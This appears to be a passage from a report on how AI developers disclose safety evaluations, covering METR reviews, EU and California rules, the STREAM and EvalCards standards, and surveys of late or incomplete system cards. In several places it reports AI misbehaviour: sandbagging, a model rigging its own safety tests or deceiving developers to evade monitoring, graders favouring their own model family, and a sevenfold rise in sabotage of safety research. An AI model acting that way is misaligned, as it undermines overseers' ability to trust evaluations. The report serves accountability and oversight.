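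METR has acknowledged that its early 2026 pilot with several AI companies fell short of robust accountability. It let each participant leave without public notice at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions such redactions only where METR considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. METR still considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

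Silent withdrawal can distort the published record even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose 30 of 100 reviews would be unfavourable and the companies withdraw from 20 of those 30. The public then sees 80 reviews, of which only 10, or 12.5%, are unfavourable. Anyone judging the industry from these reviews would underestimate the problems by more than half. Reviewers can easily remedy this by announcing at the start which companies are taking part, so that any withdrawal is visible.

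The reviews of the sabotage reports suggest that a dependent reviewer can still be useful. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's labels was incomplete and that part of a passage didn't need to be secret, and it disclosed the failed scans and the flawed test. It also said that several of the report's subclaims were weak without more analysis. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left all of that out. But these criticisms didn't threaten the release of a product, and METR agreed with the main conclusion both times, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it disagreed.

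The AI Office is in principle a stronger check than an invited reviewer, because it has a legal right to the full text and doesn't need the developer's goodwill. But it may have less time or expertise for each model than a specialist such as METR, and the code doesn't require it to tell the public whether a company's removals were justified. The two kinds of reviewer could complement each other, because the AI Office can see whatever a company withholds from a reviewer it invited.

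Employees are another check on redaction, because many of them already know what the full text contains. The US classification rules rely on this kind of knowledge when they encourage people with access to challenge improper secrecy, and they require agencies to protect those people from retribution. Goodwin notes that SB 53 also extends whistleblower protections. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or on the documents it relied on, such as the Opus 4 system card. Other reviewers could easily ask the same question, although the answer would be stronger evidence if it came from the employees.

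## What laws, codes and reporting standards ask developers to disclose

A reviewer or an employee may reveal that a developer left something out of a system card, but a regulator can usually act only if a rule required the developer to report it. The rules in force in late 2026 mostly cover tests that developers ran. Researchers have written more detailed standards, some of which cover weak tests very well, but developers don't have to follow them.

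### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model and conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also document the results and its method for identifying limitations, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The act doesn't require the provider to publish the results.

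The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's code of practice sets more detailed requirements for the companies that sign it. They send the AI Office their full reports, but the public sees at most a summary. They also promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model sandbags. Normally they must have independent outside evaluators test the model too. A company can skip this outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then justify the decision in its report.

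This is the closest the code comes to a rule on missing tests. The code also requires every signatory to assess four dangers (CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation), so the AI Office would probably notice if a report skipped one entirely. But a company doesn't have to list individual tests that it considered and dropped, or that it ran on an earlier snapshot of the model and left out of its report.

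Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider that answers a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which makes some omissions punishable in themselves. The penalty for incomplete answers applies only after the Commission has asked, however, and officials who don't know that a test exists may not think to ask about it.

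### California

California relies much more on public disclosure than the EU does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's published reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main reporting duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

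Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It can put these in a system card. A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a new report, but the developer defines "substantially" in its own framework. A developer that sets a high threshold could keep releasing improved versions without publishing a new report.

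The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. These duties therefore don't cover many of the safety properties in a system card, such as whether users become emotionally dependent on the model.

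SB 53 covers some skipped tests indirectly, though it doesn't require a list of them. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, so if it commits there to a chemical-weapons test before every release and then skips one, it breaks the law. If the framework doesn't include the test, the developer can skip it without saying so. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could drop the commitment, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

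The law requires even less disclosure about the limits of tests. A summary doesn't have to include the number of trials, the scaffold or the model version, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can simply say so. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments in an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted reporting duties don't include these audits.

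Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a robust requirement for outside verification, California may end up enforcing the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. That seems right for weak tests, because a regulator can see from a website that a developer published no report, but would need the test logs to discover that a broken tool had lowered a score. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

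### What the ban on misleading statements adds

SB 53 prohibits developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A developer makes a false statement if it claims to have run a biology test that it never ran. If it writes that it "found no evidence" of dangerous biological ability without having looked for any, the sentence is true but probably misleading. A low score from a weak test is harder to judge. The exemption should protect the developer if it honestly and reasonably believed the test was adequate. But it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable if its own engineers had warned that the scaffold was broken.

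The ban on misleading statements may also encourage developers to write less, since a card that never mentions chemical weapons contains no misleading statement about them. Large developers must still summarize the assessments they ran, but they don't have to mention ones they didn't run. A law that also required developers to report missing assessments would remove the advantage of leaving them out, and truthfully reporting that something wasn't tested carries very little legal risk.

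The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general has to sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The damage to the company's reputation may well be greater, particularly if customers rely on its system cards.

Some disclosures go only to the state of California. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. California exempts both kinds of report from its public records law, so a reader of the system card may never learn about a problem the state knows about.

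### Other states and voluntary commitments

New York's RAISE Act won't require developers to publish reports until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, so it will probably do little more than SB 53 about tests that nobody ran. She announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Two useful points of comparison between SB 53 and other state texts, such as Illinois' SB 315, are whether an outsider has to audit the developer and whether the developer has to list the tests it skipped.

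Companies have made voluntary commitments too. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks and explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce either commitment in court. An auditor with access to a company's logs could still find tests that were left out of the system card, but the public would benefit only if the auditor could report them.

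### The STREAM standard

The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law only encourages developers to follow industry best practices. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, describes good practice in detail for one kind of test, chemical and biological benchmarks. The team started from common faults in earlier reports and consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent reports, to check whether their scores would be similar.

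The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What developers should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards left on, and the prompts and tools |
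| Performance | 3 | Typical or highest scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Human scores and how testers obtained them, or why there are none and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time for review, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline has to meet 19, while a test with a human baseline and written answers graded by a model has to meet 23.

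Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. A report scores 0.5 if it meets all of the minimum, 1 if it also meets all or most of the further requirements, and 0 otherwise. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For example, "47.3% (95% interval 42.1% to 52.5%)" would score 0.5, and adding "over ten runs" would raise it to 1. "47.3% over ten runs" would score 0 because it includes no measure of uncertainty.

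Graders consider only what is in the report. If a system card leaves out a benchmark's published human baseline, the card gets no credit for it. This strict rule spares readers from having to piece together evidence from several documents, as they had to with OpenAI's Pro models.

The minimum disclosure on model versions is which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards. A developer that tested only a different version can still earn full credit by also estimating the difference in capability, even if it only describes the difference briefly in words. OpenAI's original o1 card would probably have scored 0 on this criterion. The corrected card would have scored much higher, even without a repeated test.

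The elicitation criteria address much of what makes a low score hard to interpret. For full credit, the developer must describe its prompts, tools and scaffolding in detail and state the time or token limits. It must also say whether the testers tried to get around the safeguards and how much effort they put in, for instance in hours. If refusals affected the result, it should say by how much. With these facts, readers could tell that the virology score discussed earlier was low only because the model refused 30% of the questions.

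For a human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and how much time and help they had. Participants' motivation also matters, because bored or rushed experts will score too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline can compare its model with another model, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model is only slightly better than the last, so every comparison can look reassuring while the absolute level of danger keeps rising. Anthropic made such a comparison when it found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and it could run into this problem if it keeps making such comparisons for long enough.

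STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details without losing credit if an independent party vouches for them, and redact most of a sample question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. One of its examples of a good answer is less convincing because it lists "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence for a hypothetical developer's conclusion. Six government experts had confirmed the risk category based partly on that testing, which helps, but readers would know almost nothing about what the tests measured.

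STREAM's interpretation criteria come closest to requiring developers to show whether a decision would change if the results were worse. The developer has to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether it registered this in advance. It also has to say how capable the model might become over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it and, for full credit, when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, including AI self-improvement. A forecast of this kind in the Mythos 5.2 card could have prepared readers for Anthropic's announcement the next day.

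### What a high STREAM score doesn't mean

STREAM scores how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for a very poor test by describing every flaw in it. This approach is sensible because the reporting lets outsiders judge the test for themselves, but a company that advertised its STREAM score as a safety rating would be misusing it.

The criteria also apply only to tests that appear in the report, so a developer could raise its average by reporting fewer of them. Suppose its descriptions of two tests each earn 90% of the available points and its descriptions of eight others each earn 40%, for an average of 50%. If it omits the eight, its average rises to 90%, but readers learn less about its testing.

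STREAM requires developers to disclose some omissions within a test. If they ran only some of the questions, they have to give the original number of questions and explain how they chose which to run. They also have to say if they didn't try other test conditions or didn't check an automated grader against people or another grader. Describing the threats behind each test makes it easier for readers to spot a threat that has no test, but developers don't have to list the missing tests.

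McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work of reporting with a three-page template, in which details shared by several tests appear only once, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The form mostly covers things that a careful team already knows, which helps answer developers who might object that no team has time for such a long form in the week before a launch. If filling it in reveals that the team doesn't know which snapshot it tested, the team should fix that problem before the launch anyway.

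### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two later proposals with similar names cover evaluations of all kinds. One of them, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), reviews 68 papers and proposes a short summary card with fixed fields for input and output types, languages tested, capability and safety results, and third-party risk assessments. It recommends that developers also publish a procedure for challenging claims, with a timetable and a team responsible for answering.

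Fixed fields make gaps much easier to see. On the card that Dhar and colleagues filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, every safety field and every third-party assessment field reads "N.A". A reader could easily miss these gaps in a long report without fixed fields. But a reader can't tell from "N.A" whether the developer skipped the tests, ran them without publishing the results, or considered them irrelevant. Writing "not run", "withheld" or "not applicable" instead would distinguish these cases and take almost no extra space.

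In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues released Evaluation Cards, an online platform that combines existing records about models, benchmarks and results, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It shows readers what is missing, in technical detail for researchers or in plain language for everyone else, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It doesn't give grades or set a pass mark. Developers should resist this approach less than STREAM's scores, but it also puts less pressure on them to improve.

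The platform is based on a broader checklist, drawn from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. The checklist includes a question that neither STREAM nor EvalCards explicitly includes: "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" It also covers the "file-drawer" risk that evaluators may leave unwelcome results unpublished. Other questions concern when a test becomes saturated, whether the model recognised the test, and how evaluators looked for sandbagging. Reuel and colleagues are using the checklist to find out where experts agree. It isn't an adopted standard, and they kept many of its questions off the platform, as they did with preregistration.

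A developer that is hiding a bad result can also answer "no" to the question about unreported runs. The checklist mentions one partial remedy, a cryptographic commitment. Before testing, the developer writes its plan and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the file. Nobody can work out a detailed plan from its hash, but changing a single word would produce a different hash. When the developer later releases the plan or shows it to a reviewer, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. This would suit tests that a developer can't describe publicly in advance.

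Like any registration, a hash can't rule out earlier test runs. The developer could also publish hashes of ten plans and later release only the plan that suited its results. An outside registry could prevent that by recording how many plans each developer commits to for each model.

### The need without a standard

Readers need to know which tests the developer didn't run, which tests were weak, and which ones the model helped with. The texts cover these needs very unevenly:

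| Text | Tests not run | Weak tests | Model participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU act and code | Must justify the absence of outside evaluators | Methods and results go to the AI Office | No specific duty |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promised the test | Summaries of results, and a ban on misleading statements | No specific duty |
| STREAM | Gaps within a reported test | Detailed, for chemistry and biology | Grading only |
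| EvalCards | Empty fields, without reasons | Benchmark, metric and prompting | None |
| Evaluation Cards checklist | Unreported runs and publication limits | Detailed, for any subject | Mainly grading |

Existing disclosure rules and standards cover weak tests best. If a developer applied STREAM to all its dangerous-capability tests, readers could identify most of the weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed for Opus 4.6, as well as some that other companies leave out. Nobody has yet combined the parts needed to cover tests that were not run. EvalCards has fixed fields, the Evaluation Cards checklist includes a question about unreported runs, and SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding. A standard could combine them by requiring an entry for every danger in the framework, even if the entry is only "not run" and a reason.

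These texts set no standard for disclosing a model's part in its own evaluation, beyond grading. Under STREAM, a developer has to name the model that graded the answers, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another automated grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. A reader could therefore find out that a model had graded itself. But none of the texts specifically requires a developer to say whether the model repaired the test software, analysed the results or drafted the report, where it could change a result with the least chance of anyone noticing.

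The research literature may have neglected this because it pays little attention to how tests are run. Of the 730 recommendations that Reuel and colleagues collected, 320 concerned reporting and transparency, and only 15 concerned the tools and technical setup used to run an evaluation. Leaving that setup to engineers was reasonable when people wrote all the test software, but it is harder to justify now that a model may have written the software that scores it.

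SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that secretly rigged its own safety tests might meet that definition. But the developer would report the incident confidentially to the state, and only if it had discovered the deception. A model's error that involved no deception wouldn't count.

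A two-line note can tell readers which model helped, what it did and how closely a person checked its work. For example, the change log for the codebook that Reuel and colleagues used to classify recommendations records that GPT-5.2 produced the first draft, and that a team member then reviewed and corrected it, regenerated some sections and made substantial edits.

### An invented disclosure record

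The record below is for Heron 2, a model that, like its developer, is invented. It gives a reason for each gap, the testing details listed in STREAM, and facts about model participation that no standard yet requires. In this example, the developer set its limits before testing and filed them with an outside institute.

| | Help with chemical weapons | Biology troubleshooting | Sabotage of code |
|---|---|---|---|
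| Status | Not run on any version | Run on a helpful-only version of the release candidate | Run on the release candidate |
| Reason or method | The chemists we hired were not available before launch | A random 60 of the benchmark's 100 questions, three runs, one scaffold | 1,000 tasks. The release candidate graded every transcript but could not edit transcripts or scoring code |
| Result | None | 58% correct (95% interval 45% to 71%) | The model flagged 12 transcripts, and people confirmed all 12 |
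| Main weakness | No evidence either way | The interval includes our limit of 65%, and a better scaffold could raise the score | The model may miss its own faults. People read 300 of the 988 transcripts it passed and found no sabotage, so the true rate could be as high as 2.2% |
| Effect on release | We applied our chemical safeguards without a result | We did not rule out the danger, and applied our biological safeguards | We would have delayed release if the rate could have been above 3% |
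| Next step | An outside laboratory will test the released version. We will publish the result by 1 March, whatever it is | We will run all 100 questions with three scaffolds by 1 February | Another company's model will grade all 1,000 transcripts by 1 February |

The biology interval is wide because the test has only 60 questions, which gives a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points. Repeating the same questions three times doesn't narrow it much. For the sabotage test, the upper limit from the rule of three is about 1% of the transcripts the model passed, or roughly 10 of the 988. Adding the 12 confirmed cases gives 22 in 1,000, assuming the people who read the sample didn't miss any sabotage.

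## How complete, punctual and accurate published reports have been

The published reports that researchers have surveyed contain much less than the invented record for Heron 2, and they differ greatly between companies. The surveys rely mainly on public documents, so they can measure what a developer has disclosed but not how much it has tested.

### Three detailed reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests. All three companies had promised to test for these risks, and their reports were among the most detailed of the time. Two researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three researchers settled disagreements together,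 and the companies could object before the scores became final.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. The reporting on any single test met far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long questions about biological risk. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Each company could improve its reports considerably by copying what its rivals already do.

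None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Some of the omissions change how the results look. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends the harder version, though it published that recommendation only later. OpenAI named the version it had used, but readers had no warning that the easier version might hide a difference.

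Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The virology comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts, because they had answered the harder version of the test. Even so, readers told that a model is about as good as an expert would get a very different impression of the danger than readers told only that it is better than the developer's last model.

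The sample was small and covered only one kind of danger. Reed and colleagues left out red teaming and trials with people because STREAM doesn't cover them. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. It didn't exist when the companies published their reports, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. The scores also can't show that a test is missing. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

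### Which dangers companies report on

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, publishes an index that grades companies on their safety practices. The index is better than STREAM for identifying missing tests because the institute starts from a list of dangers and looks for results on each.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at companies ranked below the top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Its table of dangerous-capability tests listed tests of automated AI research only for those three. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people attack with chemical or biological weapons, but gave no methods, scope or classification. The table had no entries for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

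The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses evidence that staff collected on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The table below summarizes their findings on each company's main model.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
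| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deception and flattery only | Same tests as for misalignment |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One capability score, not used to assess risk | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

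Meta improved the most between the two editions. It described its weapons tests for Llama 4 in general terms, but for Muse Spark it reported methods and results in four of the five areas.

None of the nine companies reported a trial comparing how well people did a dangerous task with and without help from its main model. Anthropic had run such trials on Opus 4.6 but didn't repeat them for Opus 4.7. An outside laboratory had run one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an older model.

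A published card may rely on an older report for details of safety tests. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, referred readers to its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for more details. Google had also changed the newer model after its final round of safety tests, although it described the changes.

A "no" in the index could mean that the company didn't run a test or that it didn't publish the result. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Its seven expert reviewers gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral an F for risk assessment mainly because there was so little to assess.

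The overall grades are less useful for judging reports because they also depend on matters such as military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked.

Even the factual entries need checking. In its 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute listed human and expert baselines for the biology and chemistry section of Gemini 2.5 Pro's report, but Reed and colleagues found no comparison with experts. They may have read different versions, since Google revised the report during 2025, or one of them may have made a mistake. Reed and colleagues are probably more reliable on this point because they checked each test separately and gave Google a chance to object.

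### Published results for Chinese models

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a much larger survey of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. Nine of the 31 had results at or before launch, and the rest had them later. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety statement that wasn't specific enough to count.

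SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, not general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the sample included 741 product models and 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions.

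That rule avoids crediting proxy results, but it makes the percentage depend heavily on how many versions a developer releases. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and tests only the largest, the other seven count as having no result. If each of the 31 results had come from a different family of eight, crediting whole families would have raised coverage from 3.6% to 29%. The real effect could be much smaller, but this dependence is one reason SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages.

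The sample starts in March 2023, when OpenAI published its GPT-4 card, about two years before system cards for language models became common. An average over the whole period may therefore understate what Chinese developers publish now.

Baptista's *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* makes clear that the SemiAnalysis survey assessed public disclosure, not internal testing, so it doesn't show that developers left 96% of their models untested. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but that statement doesn't show how any particular model performed. Outside organisations can also hold test results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety testing by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, which examined 15 models from three companies in 2025 but mostly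 kept the results anonymous.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% figure is not enough to conclude that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. Under the same rules, some American releases would also count as having no result, such as the Pro versions for which OpenAI relied on results from its ordinary models.

Another finding depends less on how the firm counted versions. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have, so the leading American and Chinese developers do differ in what they disclose. SemiAnalysis attributed this partly to China's binding rules, which mainly govern applications and their effects on users and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.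 The French developer Mistral also had no such results in the Future of Life Institute's table.

### A close reading of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Large surveys can count disclosures but seldom check whether a summary fairly represents the results behind it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, does this for one Anthropic card. It also compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documentation and didn't test the models.

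They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on the company's own test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers couldn't use. The other two companies had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about how its models compared with others and about contamination, although it had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

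Simula's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gave too little emphasis to unfavorable findings, placing them beneath a reassuring headline. The card reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reported that the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

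Simula's summary gives the sevenfold increase in sabotage without the underlying rates, which makes it hard to judge. An increase from 5% to 35% would be far more serious than one from 0.1% to 0.7%, though both are sevenfold. A large relative increase still seems important enough to mention in the opening summary, along with the actual rates.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for adding, without explicit notice to users, a safeguard that makes the model do worse on advanced tasks. The safeguard may be sensible, but it makes scores harder to interpret, because customers may be using a model that performs worse than the one Anthropic tested. Without notice, they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the safeguard or from a limit of the model.

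Close reading requires more judgement than counting, and a study of one card is weak evidence of how common these faults are. Simula saw similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.5, though, and considered the problem industry-wide.

### Late and missing reports

People who have to decide on launch day whether to use a model can't consult a system card published weeks later. The best-known delays happened in 2025.

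Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and described it as its most capable model yet, but didn't publish a card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this seemed to break several public promises. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

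Google DeepMind told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It didn't say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google had still not published a card on 9 April. It published a short one about a week later, roughly three weeks after the release. The version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June.

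On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to outside developers without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate one. In May it included safety results for the model on a new web page. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the White House pledge, which didn't cover models weaker than the state of the art. But the developer decides what counts as frontier, and a less capable model can still be worse at refusing harmful requests. OpenAI could have published a one-page card listing the tests it had run on GPT-4.1 and explaining why it considered results from stronger models sufficient for the rest.

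xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had run dangerous-capability tests, but readers had no results to examine. The Future of Life Institute links to a Grok 4 card whose file name is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The card included tests of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge, as well as deception and persuasion.

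A six-week delay is long when a developer may soon replace the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so if the Opus 4.5 card had been about six weeks late, it would have been missing for more than half the time Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus.

By November 2025 xAI was publishing its cards on time, or nearly so. The file name of its Grok 4.1 card is dated 17 November, the day the model was released. But the Future of Life Institute found that the card included no tests of automated AI research and assigned no level of risk, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in the company's assessment.

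Nolan and Kahn also mention that in 2025 OpenAI published its card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after the tool's first release, and that critics found Meta's Llama 4 report short on detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies couldn't keep even basic transparency promises, they were releasing models too quickly.

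Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their summaries before or at release. A large developer that repeated Google's or xAI's delay with a frontier model could now be violating the law in addition to breaking its own promise.

A company can publish a system card on time but leave supporting evidence for later. Anthropic said in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 that a sabotage risk report would follow shortly after the launch, and added a link when it published the report on 10 February. Anthropic had disclosed this short delay in advance, but anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day did not yet have the company's full argument that the risk of sabotage was very low.

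A card published at launch can also come too late to help anyone judge the risks of internal use, because developers' own staff often use a model extensively before the public can. A model that might sabotage research or escape control could do so during that period. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse.

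### Corrections after publication

Anthropic keeps a dated changelog at the front of its cards. On the day it released Opus 4.5, it corrected its statement that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1. It had also used the public test questions. It then replaced a chart of scores on those test questions with scores on questions the model hadn't trained on. Without the correction, readers might have mistaken memorised answers for reasoning ability.

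Anthropic lowered several scores slightly in the Opus 4.6 changelog after improving its method for detecting cheating. On BrowseComp, a 1,266-question test of finding information on the web, the new method flagged three more answers by a single agent. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The method also flagged 11 answers by a group of agents working together. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked solutions blocked, and eight answers were still correct, so the group's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

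The corrections are too small to matter much, but Anthropic reported them well. It gave the date, the old and new values and the reason. It also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so readers can see that the other single-agent scores might still include undetected cheating.

The Opus 4.6 system card originally said that Anthropic had committed to sabotage reports for "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities. Five days after the launch, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", saying it wanted to match its earlier commitment. The new wording excludes any model that outperforms Opus 4.5 but isn't a frontier model.

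The earlier card supports this explanation, because in it Anthropic had promised reports for frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. The corrected text omits "clearly", so it is still slightly stricter than that promise. A reader who compared a saved copy of the first wording with the corrected version online might have suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening a promise, but the changelog made the change easy to check.

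By 6 March 2026, the log had an entry for a change of 0.1 percentage points in a general knowledge score but none for the known problems with its sabotage test on suspicious side tasks. Anthropic had described those problems privately to METR, which published them on 12 March. Benchmark errors are easier to correct because there is a definite new number to print, but Anthropic could have added a note that the side-task score was probably too high and that it didn't yet have a better one.

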